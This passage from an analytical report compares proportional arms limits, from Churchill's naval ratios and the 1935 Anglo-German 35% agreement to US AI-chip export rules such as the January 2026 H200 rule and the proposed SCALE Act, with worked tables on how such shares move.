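| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 1.45 |
| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 1.46 |
| 1913 | 7 | 3 | 1.63 |
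| 1914 | 3 | 1 | 1.71 |

By this count, Britain did not have a 60% margin until 1913, the year after Churchill announced it. The margin was lowest in 1909, during a public scare about German shipbuilding. Parliament authorised eight large ships for 1909–10, up from two the year before, according to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare.

Britain's lead in launches also narrowed when all armoured ships are counted. Britain launched 35 to Germany's 13 from 1903 to 1907, but only 21 to Germany's 18 from 1908 to November 1912, according to official figures in Hansard (1912).

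The choice of what to count could greatly change how two fleets compared. Hansard (1911) records that in March 1911 Britain had 14 armoured ships under construction and Germany had 12. When a member of Parliament suggested that the two countries were nearly level, Churchill's predecessor, Reginald McKenna, objected that British ships took only 24 months to build. If two countries finish the same number of ships each year, the one that builds faster has fewer under construction at any moment.

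Historians' counts for 1914 also differ. Bönker gives Britain 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, including unfinished ones, and Germany 26, which is 58% of the British number. *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold 2023) counts only ships that were first-rate in a given year and finds that Britain had 1.48 times as many as Germany, which would put Germany at 68%, just above Tirpitz's target. Skold still considers the German fleet a failure because it could not break Britain's wartime blockade or win a decisive battle.

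### Two ships for one

Churchill's speech also set out what Britain would build over the next six years in response to different German programmes:

| German ships each year | German total | British ships each year | British total | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 (existing law) | 12 | 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 21 | 1.75 |
| 2, 3, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 14 | 4, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 25 | 1.79 |
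| 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 15 | 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 | 27 | 1.80 |

Britain would build two ships for each one that Germany added to its existing programme. This was harsher than a 60% margin. Suppose Britain has 16 ships and Germany has 10, and Germany builds ten more. To keep a 60% margin, Britain would build 16, and Germany would still have 62.5% of the British number. At two for one, Britain would build 20, and Germany would have 56%. Under that rule, each ship Germany added would take Tirpitz further from his target of two thirds of the British number.

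That was the intention. Churchill wrote to a retired admiral in February 1912 that nothing would dishearten Germany more than proof that its efforts would leave it "more hopelessly behind-hand" (Maurer, 2014).

Churchill thought percentages were a measure for peacetime. He told Parliament that in a war, navies should measure their strength "by subtraction", because evenly matched fleets would destroy each other's ships one for one until only the larger fleet had any left. Subtraction is close to the difference form of the contest functions described earlier. In the example, two-for-one building raises Britain's lead from 6 ships to 16, so Britain gains on both measures.

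Churchill also promised to match German cuts. He expected Germany to start three capital ships in 1913 and Britain to start five. If both took a "holiday" from building that year, Germany would save £6–7 million and its relative position would hardly change. The two governments wouldn't have to negotiate, since Britain normally waited for Germany to start its ships.

### Haldane's mission and the naval holidays

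A month before the speech, the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, had gone to Berlin to look for a settlement. German leaders wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war and to support their claims to more colonies, while Britain wanted a substantial cut in German shipbuilding. Bönker thinks the talks could not have succeeded, because neither country would accept a deal that left it worse off and Tirpitz could block any compromise.

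The ratio became less of an obstacle, but Britain and Germany still did not agree to build fewer ships. In April 1909, according to Weapons and Warfare, Britain would have accepted a 60% margin, but Tirpitz would concede only 4:3, or 75% of Britain's strength for Germany. In February 1913 he told a committee of the Reichstag, the German parliament, that he could accept 16:10, the same 60% margin. The Spectator reported that Churchill said the next month that the two governments practically agreed on the proportions, though by "an independent coincidence of opinion" and not by a bargain.

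Churchill repeated the holiday offer in March and October 1913, proposing that Britain drop four ships and Germany two. The Kaiser had already said, in reply to the first offer, that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. In February 1914 Tirpitz told the Reichstag's budget committee that Germany would reject even a formal proposal.

According to Maurer, Tirpitz feared that a pause would encourage the navy's opponents in the Reichstag and the treasury. It might also have put shipyard workers out of work. Skold points out that the pause had a loophole that favoured Britain. It would have applied only to yards in Britain, so Canada and the other dominions could have gone on building.

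The offers also had critics in Britain. Hansard (1913) records an opposition member calling Churchill's position undignified. The member suggested that Germany had answered the latest offer with an extra £4 million for military aircraft. Churchill asked whether the member really believed the Germans had drawn up that plan in the few days since the speech.

In his last attempt, Churchill planned to visit Kiel in mid-1914 and propose a naval holiday, limits on ship size and mutual inspections. The Foreign Secretary and the Prime Minister stopped him from going.

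Bönker dismisses the later talk of holidays as propaganda. Maurer thinks Churchill meant the proposal seriously and cites the German ambassador in London, who reported the same. But Churchill admitted in May 1914 that he did not expect an agreement. He also hoped a German refusal would help him defend his budget against critics in his own party, though he could still have been sincere.

### Why Germany slowed down

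Maurer (1992) argues in *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914* that Churchill's standard worked. In his account, leaders in both countries saw a benefit in mutual restraint after 1912, and Churchill's modified tit-for-tat strategy played a critical part in controlling the race. Germany had been starting four large ships a year, but from 1912 it planned only two or three. The Kaiser still wanted more in the spring of 1914, but according to Maurer's later article, even Tirpitz had concluded by then that extra ships would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead.

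This last piece of evidence is the strongest because it shows the man behind the German programme accepting that more building would be self-defeating. The timing of the slowdown supports Maurer's case less, since the 1908 law had scheduled the drop from four ships a year to two well before Churchill announced anything. Within about three months of hearing his two-for-one threat, the Reichstag approved three additional ships. The threat failed to stop that increase, although it may have helped to prevent another.

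The main alternative explanation is that Germany needed the money for its army. By Skold's figures, the navy received 66% of the increase in German defence spending in 1911, 8.8% in 1912 and 1.8% in 1913. Total defence spending rose from 2.8% of national product in 1912 to 3.7% in 1913, so Germany was still arming quickly, but the new money was going to the army.

Germany was also short of money. Its national debt had roughly doubled since 1898, and the treasury secretary resigned in 1912 rather than accept higher naval spending. Skold reports that Tirpitz opposed another naval law in 1914 because he could not get the funds. He thought one might be possible later, since Germany's economy was growing faster than Britain's.

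Both explanations are probably partly right. British building raised the cost of reaching a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's, while the army was taking most of Germany's new money. But if the futility of competing had alone deterred Germany, it should have had more effect in 1909, when Britain authorised eight ships in one year. German leaders kept to their programme of four ships a year until it ended, and they changed priorities when the threat on land grew.

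Churchill's threat was also believable only because Britain could pay for it. British naval spending rose from £31.3 million in 1907–08 to £40.4 million in 1910–11, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*, and Skold puts the 1914 figure at £51.6 million. New taxes in the 1909 budget helped cover the increase. A country with less money than its rival could announce the same ratio, but the rival would have little reason to give up the race.

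Britain's lead did not make Germany less hostile. Bönker argues that the naval race left behind mutual distrust and made German leaders fear losing their place as a world power, though he doesn't think it caused the decision for war in 1914.

### Thirty-five percent of a moving total

By 1935 Germany had a much smaller navy. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles had limited it to six battleships, six light cruisers, 24 destroyers and torpedo boats, and no submarines. If every ship were the maximum size the treaty allowed for replacements, that fleet would weigh about 108,000 tons. Hitler's government was already ignoring these limits when it offered to accept a new one.

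According to the Office of the Historian's *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, June 18, 1935*, talks began in London on 4 June 1935 and produced an agreement in two weeks. The text, in the Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935), limited Germany's total tonnage to 35% of the combined tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. The two governments called this limit permanent.

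In principle, the 35% applied separately to each type of ship. While the treaties of 1922 and 1930 still set British totals, those totals determined Germany's allowance:

| Type | British treaty total (tons) | German share | German allowance (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 35% | 183,750 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 35% | 47,250 |
| Heavy cruisers | 146,800 | 35% | 51,380 |
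| Light cruisers | 192,200 | 35% | 67,270 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 35% | 52,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 45% | 23,715 |
| All types | 1,201,700 | 35% | 420,595 |

The rows for Germany add up to 5,270 tons more than the overall limit because submarines had a special rule. Germany had the right to as much submarine tonnage as the whole Commonwealth, but promised not to exceed 45% of that tonnage unless it decided that circumstances required more. It would then have to notify Britain and discuss the matter before building. Any extra submarines had to fit within the overall 35% limit, so Germany would have to give up the same tonnage of other ships.

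The two governments also allowed for tonnage limits that didn't divide evenly into whole ships. For example, 51,380 tons is enough for five 10,000-ton heavy cruisers, with 1,380 tons left over. The governments could agree on small adjustments so that Germany didn't lose the remainder.

If no treaty limited British tonnage, the 35% would apply to the ships the Commonwealth actually had. This rule took effect when the treaty totals lapsed at the end of 1936, leaving Germany's allowance with no fixed ceiling. In 1937 Britain laid down five battleships of 35,000 tons each. Once finished, they would entitle Germany to another 61,250 tons, almost enough for two such battleships. If Britain scrapped ships without replacing them, Germany's allowance would shrink.

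Shipbuilding by other countries did not change the 35:100 ratio. If another power built on an exceptional scale, Germany could ask Britain to discuss the situation, but the ratio would stand unless both agreed to change it. This ruled out an escalator clause like the one in the 1930 treaty. But other countries could still raise Germany's allowance by prompting Britain to build. If Britain built a 35,000-ton battleship to face Japan in the Pacific, Germany could add 12,250 tons in the North Sea. Likewise, if the United States bought chips to keep ahead of one country, it would raise the allowance of any other country whose compute was pegged to its own.

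The agreement restrained only Germany, so the two fleets would ratchet upwards only if Britain responded to each German increase by building more ships.

### How far Germany built

Hitler denounced the agreement on 28 April 1939, when Germany was still well below its limits. Its five modern capital ships in service had a declared weight of 82,000 tons, about 45% of the 183,750 tons in the table. Two larger battleships, *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz*, were afloat but unfinished. They would have brought the declared total to 152,000 tons. Germany understated the weight of its ships, so the true total with those two would have been around 180,000 tons.

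Germany had launched one aircraft carrier, which it never completed, and its first heavy cruiser entered service the day after Hitler's speech. It came closest to its limit in submarines, and in December 1938 it gave notice that it would go beyond 45% towards equality with Britain. By a rough count, all German ships in service in April 1939 came to 15% to 20% of Commonwealth tonnage, about half of what the agreement allowed.

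The agreement raised the legal limit on the German navy from about 108,000 tons to 420,595 and let Germany have submarines again. A June 1935 newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive listed what Germany could now add, including two 20,000-ton aircraft carriers, five large cruisers and 43,000 tons of destroyers.

It is harder to show that Germany built more because of the agreement. Germany had laid down *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, its two largest warships in 1939, and launched its first new submarine before the two governments exchanged notes. Its shipyards could not build fast enough afterward to fill the allowance, so a higher or lower ratio would probably have made little difference before 1939. The agreement mainly gave Germany legal cover, because other countries could no longer treat every new German warship as a breach that might justify a response, although none had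 shown much willingness to enforce the old limits.

British ministers had a reasonable case for accepting it. A fleet at 35% would be far weaker than the one Tirpitz had wanted, and the alternative was probably a German navy with no agreed limit. But the limit would constrain Germany only once its fleet reached 35%, and Hitler withdrew from the agreement before then. In January 1939, before withdrawing, he ordered Plan Z, which included ten battleships and four aircraft carriers and would have taken Germany well past the limit.

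In its memorandum ending the agreement, the German Government accused Britain of an "encirclement policy" that treated war with Germany as a real possibility, and argued that this policy had removed the agreement's basis. It did not complain about the ratio. It also stopped the exchange of information on warship building agreed in 1937. Britain could no longer hold Germany to 35% or count on being told what Germany was building. The British Government's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* answered that the notes of 1935 had made clear how the agreement could be changed.

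## US chip-export rules written as shares

Two recent US export rules have limited AI chips by proportion. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 limited the share of its compute that a company could place abroad, but the Commerce Department dropped it before companies had to comply. A rule of January 2026 lets companies sell certain chips to China, up to half the number of those chips they have sold for use in the United States. The United States set both rules without an agreement with China and could change either one alone, as Britain could change its naval standards before 1914.

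### Shares of a company's own compute

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule, which also contained the 10^26 threshold for model weights, sorted countries into three groups. Buyers in the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, faced few restrictions. Buyers in China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Most other countries each got a fixed allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, which is about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its allocation, and orders of up to about 1,700 H100s didn't count towards it.

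Those fixed numbers would have been too small for the big cloud companies, so the rule gave them shares instead. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for a special status and then build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. Its chips did not use up the host country's allocation, but it had to keep to these percentages:

- at least 75% of its AI compute in the United States and the 18 allies
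- no more than 7% in any one other country
- at least 50% in the United States, if the company was American

Approved companies based elsewhere got a larger fixed allowance of up to about 320,000 H100s over two years.

Suppose an American company has a million H100s and triples its stock in a year:

| Rule | With 1 million H100s | With 3 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% in the United States | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
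| At least 75% in the United States and 18 allies | 750,000 | 2,250,000 |
| At most 7% in any one other country | 70,000 | 210,000 |
| Fixed allocation for a whole country, for comparison | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The company could already put more chips in one country than that country's other large buyers together could import in three years. A smaller rival with 100,000 H100s could put only 7,000 there. To add 10,000 chips in a country where it had reached the 7% limit, either company would have to add about 143,000 to its total, most of them in the United States or allied countries, so the shares gave companies a reason to build at home.

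The share limits did not cap how much compute a country could host. Four companies with a million H100s each could together place 280,000 in the same country. The limits also did not cap any company's total compute, so they would have affected where companies built but not how fast AI developed.

The Commerce Department wanted the most powerful models to be trained and kept in places whose security the United States could trust. It also worried that China would obtain chips through third countries, by smuggling them or renting them remotely. The 7% limit would have stopped a company from moving a large part of its capacity to one country with cheap power and generous subsidies.

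Chip companies objected that the rule would push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers. Many friendly governments disliked being placed in the middle group, and only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 allies.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that he did not think the rule was "worth replacing", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Because companies never had to comply, nobody knows whether they would have kept to the percentages or how the government would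 have checked.

### Half of what Americans have bought

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wrote the conditions into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously reviewed such exports under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. Under the new rule, it considers each application on its merits if the chip and the exporter meet certain conditions.

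The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and it must fall below limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the rule | under 21,000 | under 6,500 | – |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
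| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | no |

The MI325X only just qualifies, while the Blackwell chips that American companies now prefer are far over both limits.

For each chip model, an exporter must show that the total TPP exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application. Every H200 has the same TPP, so for that model the limit is also 50% of the number of chips shipped to those customers.

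The exporter must also certify or document several other things:

- Sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- The chips are not for military users or weapons programmes, and such users will not get remote access to them.
- The buyer has procedures for screening its own customers, and the exporter has listed any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
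- An independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from each shipment before it leaves.

The testing requirement also helps the government collect its 25%. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing, and a separate proclamation puts a 25% tariff on them when they do. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that this tariff may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

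CNAS doubts anyone can enforce the certifications. Once chips are in China, a company can pass them to another company or let a banned user reach them over the internet. Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services, so a cloud company such as Alibaba is unlikely to report a customer the government wants to keep secret. Huawei probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

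The supply condition has the opposite problem. If BIS took the condition literally, it might have to refuse every application. H200s need the same TSMC production lines and advanced packaging as Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had already said its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, the main supplier of the memory these chips use, had sold its entire output through 2026. CNAS doubts that an exporter could credibly promise that sales to China would not reduce the supply for American buyers.

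#### What BIS can change

An exporter who meets every condition is entitled only to a case-by-case review, and BIS and the other agencies involved can still refuse the licence. They can also approve an application that breaks the 50% limit, since a presumption of denial makes refusal likely but not certain. BIS did not have to consult the public before issuing the rule, and it could change the percentage or the performance limits just as quickly. CNAS therefore regards the rule as a statement of current policy, not a hard constraint.

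Officials can also choose how quickly to approve licences. Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 licences, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

China, unlike the parties to the Washington naval treaty, has no assurance about the limit it will face next year, so it has reason to build up its own industry even while the limit is generous.

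### How CNAS arrived at 890,000

BIS did not publish the number of chips that the 50% share would allow. CNAS estimated it from Epoch AI's sales data:

1. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The H200 reached customers only in the second quarter of 2024, and CNAS estimates that it accounted for about 2 million of the total.
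2. In early 2025 the United States had 74.4% of the world's AI compute, and all other countries except China had 11.5%. From this, CNAS assumes that American customers bought about 85% of the H200s sold, or 1.7 million.
3. Half of 1.7 million is 850,000.
4. AMD's sales of the MI325X were equal in computing power to about 97,000 H200s. The same two steps give about 41,000.

Together these come to roughly 890,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS calculates that this is about twice the capacity of the world's largest data centre and nearly as much as OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025.

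The estimate of 2 million H200s sold is the least certain input. The limit for that chip would be about 640,000 if Nvidia had sold 1.5 million, and about 1.06 million if it had sold 2.5 million. Nvidia knows the true figure and has to give it to BIS when it applies for a licence.

The total also depends on which chips the administration is willing to license. CNAS counted only the H200 and MI325X because they are the only eligible chips that bring in the 25% tariff. But older chips such as the H100 are also below the performance limits, and each has its own 50% allowance. If BIS licensed all the eligible models, CNAS estimates that China could import 2.3 million H200-equivalents. The choice of chips could therefore matter more than the percentage, since raising the share from 50% to 100% for the two tariffed chips would allow only about 1.8 million.

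#### Against China's own production

CNAS compares the 890,000 with what Chinese factories might make in 2026, based on the average of two forecasts for Huawei's Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected 300,000 of the 910C model, with a shortage of advanced memory limiting production. Bloomberg expected 600,000 of the 910C and 100,000 of a newer model, the 910D. Converted by TPP, the two forecasts average 390,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS's figures imply that a 910C has about three quarters of the TPP of an H200, which would put the forecasts at about 230,000 and 550,000 H200-equivalents.

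By this estimate, the rule would let China import more than twice as much computing power as it could make in the year. But the 890,000 import figure is close to a lifetime total, while the 390,000 production figure covers one year. If Chinese output stayed level, total production would pass the import allowance early in the third year. CNAS also warns that output could be much higher if China solved its memory shortage. However, chips that arrive in 2026 are more useful in a race than the same number arriving two years later.

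### Why the share behaves like a fixed number

The limit for China is half the number of chips Americans have bought to date, so it rises by one chip for every two that Americans buy. Americans have almost stopped buying H200s. Nvidia's Hopper sales peaked around the end of 2024 and then fell sharply as customers moved to newer chips. CNAS therefore assumes that the 890,000 will not grow much.

The same percentage would have a very different effect on a chip that was still selling well. Suppose that Americans have bought 1.8 million each of two chips. They buy another 100,000 a year of the old one, while total purchases of the new one triple each year:

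| | Old chip: bought in the US | Old chip: limit for China | New chip: bought in the US | New chip: limit for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.8 million | 0.9 million | 1.8 million | 0.9 million |
| After 1 year | 1.9 million | 0.95 million | 5.4 million | 2.7 million |
| After 2 years | 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 16.2 million | 8.1 million |

After two years, the limit for the old chip has risen by 11%, while the limit for the new chip is nine times as high. If the new chip were a Blackwell B200, which has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, 8.1 million of them would equal more than 18 million H200s. CNAS warns that applying the same rule to Blackwell chips would enormously increase China's AI capacity.

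A limit set for an old chip shrinks relative to total American compute. If the American stock triples each year, an allowance of 890,000 H200s will be a ninth as large relative to it after two years. CNAS thinks this would reduce the harm to American security but not remove it. If the chip kept pace with the American stock, China's allowance would too.

The choice of period matters as much as the age of the chip. BIS counts every H200 shipped since the launch, even those that American companies have since retired. China's allowance therefore does not shrink when those companies scrap old chips, unlike Germany's naval allowance after 1936. If BIS instead compared each year's exports with that year's American purchases, the old chip in the table would give China only 50,000 a year, and the allowance would disappear as Americans stopped buying the chip.

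A cumulative count also gives the seller a reason to sell off old stock in the US. If Nvidia sold 100,000 more H200s to American customers at a discount, it could apply to sell 50,000 more to China, where buyers were paying much higher prices by late 2026.

### What BIS approved

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records for December 2025 through May 2026, which include both the H200 and the MI325X. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

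Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together 31% of the total. All four are on the US Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. The committee also found that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as low in every application, including some that named two companies the committee's chairman suspects of being fronts for smugglers.

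The approved total is very close to CNAS's estimate of the limit, and even closer if both are counted in chips, because an MI325X has about 1.3 times the TPP of an H200. In chips, CNAS's figures allow about 881,000, and BIS approved 879,868. Requests were almost four times as high, so BIS may well have approved licences until it reached 50%.

The match does not prove this. CNAS worked from rounded figures that could easily be off by 100,000 chips or more, so a match within a fraction of a percent must be partly luck. The limit also applies to each product separately, and a total near 880,000 could include too many MI325Xs and far fewer H200s than the rule allowed.

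BIS had other reasons to refuse applications, including doubts about the buyer, weak security and the effect on American supply. The requests may also exceed what customers wanted, since companies that expect rationing often ask for more than they need. Inquisitr reports that Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, saw the approval of about one chip in four as a sign of selective review.

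BIS may also have kept approving chips after the published records end. In July 2026 Reuters named a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms among the latest to receive approval, according to AsiaOne. If BIS approved those sales after May, the total would be higher than 879,868 and perhaps above CNAS's estimate of the limit. Nvidia's count of American shipments and the reasons for each refusal would settle the question, but neither is public.

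### What reached China

Almost nothing arrived for months. The records still listed the licences as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his statement covered Hong Kong as well.

The main obstacle by then was the Chinese government. In January, according to CNAS, customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary", but it published no formal ban. CNAS points out that this approach kept Beijing's options open before a summit with Trump and protected the market for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.

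Beijing loosened its policy slightly in August, letting in some H200 chips for ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites an earlier report that Beijing might let companies buy fewer than 200,000 in total. Beijing wanted them to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for running finished models.

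By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Two unnamed people told Reuters that another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, pending import approval from Beijing.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its sales forecast did not include any. She did not explain why or call the halt permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter ending 25 October.

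The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile. At roughly $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the stockpile estimate may be too high. If 80,000 is about right for the quarter and earlier shipments were as small as Kessler described, China bought roughly a tenth of what BIS had approved.

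So the 50% limit may have constrained the licences, but it did not constrain deliveries. Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. But an export limit has no effect on the total if the buyer's government sets a lower one. The American limit could start to constrain deliveries if Beijing relaxed its own limit and Nvidia resumed shipping.

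Chinese companies also had other ways to get compute that did not count towards the 50%. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful chip that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Others rented Nvidia chips in third countries, until BIS issued a rule in November 2026 to restrict the practice. Even with full compliance, the 50% limit would therefore do little to determine how much compute China had. To control that, the United States would need to limit China's total, as bills such as the SCALE Act aim to do.

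## Bills and proposals to hold China's compute to a fraction of America's

Until 2022, American policymakers generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China in key technologies. According to AI Frontiers, when the first Trump administration restricted sales to Chinese chip producers in 2018, it withheld only the latest manufacturing equipment and targeted only a few companies. The Biden administration abandoned that approach in 2022 and sought the largest possible lead. It set an absolute limit on the performance of chips sold to China and lowered it over time, while trying to stop China from making rival chips.

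The second Trump administration has gone back to relative goals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of Nvidia's H20 chip by saying it was only the company's fourth best, and officials reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the state of the art. This approach ties the chips China can buy to American progress. But American chips are so far ahead that even old ones beat anything China makes. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth, and Huawei expects its own chips to improve more slowly than Nvidia's. An 18-month rule would therefore let China buy chips increasingly far ahead of its own.

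### Moolenaar's letter

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on China, proposed two different pegs in a letter to Lutnick on 25 August 2025 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). One, which he called a "rolling technical threshold", would limit American companies to selling China chips only marginally better than the best one China could produce at a commercially relevant scale. Officials would update the limit each year from an intelligence assessment, using four measures: total processing performance (TPP), performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth.

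The other peg would hold China's total compute, including imported and domestic chips, to 10% of America's. Moolenaar thought earlier controls focused too much on individual chips and warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips".

The letter cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips. Huawei's output would be at most 1.4% of the American total by number, and a smaller share by performance. If the 10% limit had applied only to chips added that year, China could have imported more than a million.

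Moolenaar also wanted an "ever-widening gap" in compute. A fixed 10% share widens the gap only in absolute terms. For the ratio to widen as well, the percentage would have to fall over time.

### The SCALE Act

In April 2026 Moolenaar turned the letter into a bill, H.R. 8306, the *SCALE Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and any other embargoed country that the State Department designates, but China has nearly all the compute at issue. The Secretary of Commerce would publish measures of these countries' AI hardware, assess it, and set export limits within a year of the law's passage and at least annually after that.

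Under the bill, no exported chip could exceed 110% of the performance of China's best qualifying chip on any of the chosen measures, so it could be at most 10% more powerful. MeriTalk, a trade publication, wrongly described this as "up to 110% more powerful", which would mean more than twice as powerful. The Secretary could set a lower limit and would never have to approve a licence.

Under the demand test, a Chinese chip would qualify only if a Chinese company designed it, a factory in China made it, and steady mass production could meet at least 25% of a year's demand for AI hardware. Prototypes and Chinese designs manufactured in Taiwan would not count.

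The 910C might not pass. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers. If total demand were 2 million chips a year, a Chinese chip would need annual output of 500,000, or 25% of demand, to pass. CNAS used two forecasts of 910C output in 2026, 300,000 and 600,000, and the chip would pass only under the higher one. Because each chip is judged separately, two Chinese chips that each met 20% of demand would both fail, although together they met 40%.

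**Denial if no chip qualifies.** In that case the United States would refuse every application, including applications to rent chips to Chinese companies remotely.

Under the bill, the chip limit could not fall from one year to the next unless the Secretary told Congress in writing that a specific security threat required it. This would give chipmakers some predictability, but it could conflict with the demand test. Suppose the 910C qualifies in the first year, and demand then grows so much that the chip no longer meets 25% of it. The bill would then require officials to deny all licences but also forbid them to lower the limit, and it doesn't specify which rule prevails.

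The bill keeps the letter's limit on total compute and halves it, although some commentary says the bill dropped it. Officials would presume denial of any licence that would take adversaries' AI hardware above 5% of the amount in the United States. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) confirms this.

In this comparison, the Chinese total includes chips that Chinese companies can access abroad, while the American total includes only chips located in the United States and intended for use there. A chip in an American-owned data centre in Malaysia would count toward the Chinese total if a Chinese company could rent it, but not toward the American total.

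Holding China to 5% of America's compute means a 20-to-1 American lead. Estimates of the current lead range from about 7-to-1 to 12-to-1, which would put China above 5% already. The bill would therefore begin with a presumption against every export, even those the chip limit allowed, though officials could approve exceptions. Exports that stayed within the 5% would have to meet conditions much like those in the January 2026 rule, including the 50% limit for each chip.

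### How the limits would move

Suppose the 910C passes the demand test. From AI Frontiers' comparison with the H200, its TPP is about 12,000. The limit would change as follows if China mass-produced something better:

| Best qualifying Chinese chip | Its TPP | Limit for American chips | H200 (TPP 15,800) | B200 (TPP 36,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | no exports | denied | denied |
| Huawei 910C | 12,000 | 13,200 | denied | denied |
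| 20% faster than the 910C | 14,400 | 15,840 | below the limit | denied |
| Three times as fast | 36,000 | 39,600 | below the limit | below the limit |

The SCALE Act would block the H200, which the January rule allows, until China had a chip about 20% faster than the 910C. The H200 would also have to pass a memory bandwidth test, which would require a Chinese chip with about 36% more bandwidth than the 910C. After that, each time China's best chip improved, the Act would allow exports of an American chip slightly better than it.

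The limit on total compute depends instead on American construction. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the United States has roughly 14.4 million H100 equivalents and China about 2 million. Assume that the American stock triples each year and that Chinese factories add 0.4 million a year, about what CNAS expected for 2026:

| | American stock (million) | 5% of it | China's stock without imports | Room for imports |
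|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 14.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | none |
| After 1 year | 43.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | none |
| After 2 years | 129.6 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

Under the bill, China's allowance would rise by one H100 equivalent for every 20 that American companies install at home. The bill would block nearly all imports for more than a year, then allow them in large numbers unless Chinese production had grown enough to fill the allowance. After two years, it would allow imports of about four times as many chips as BIS approved between December 2025 and May 2026.

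### What each peg rewards

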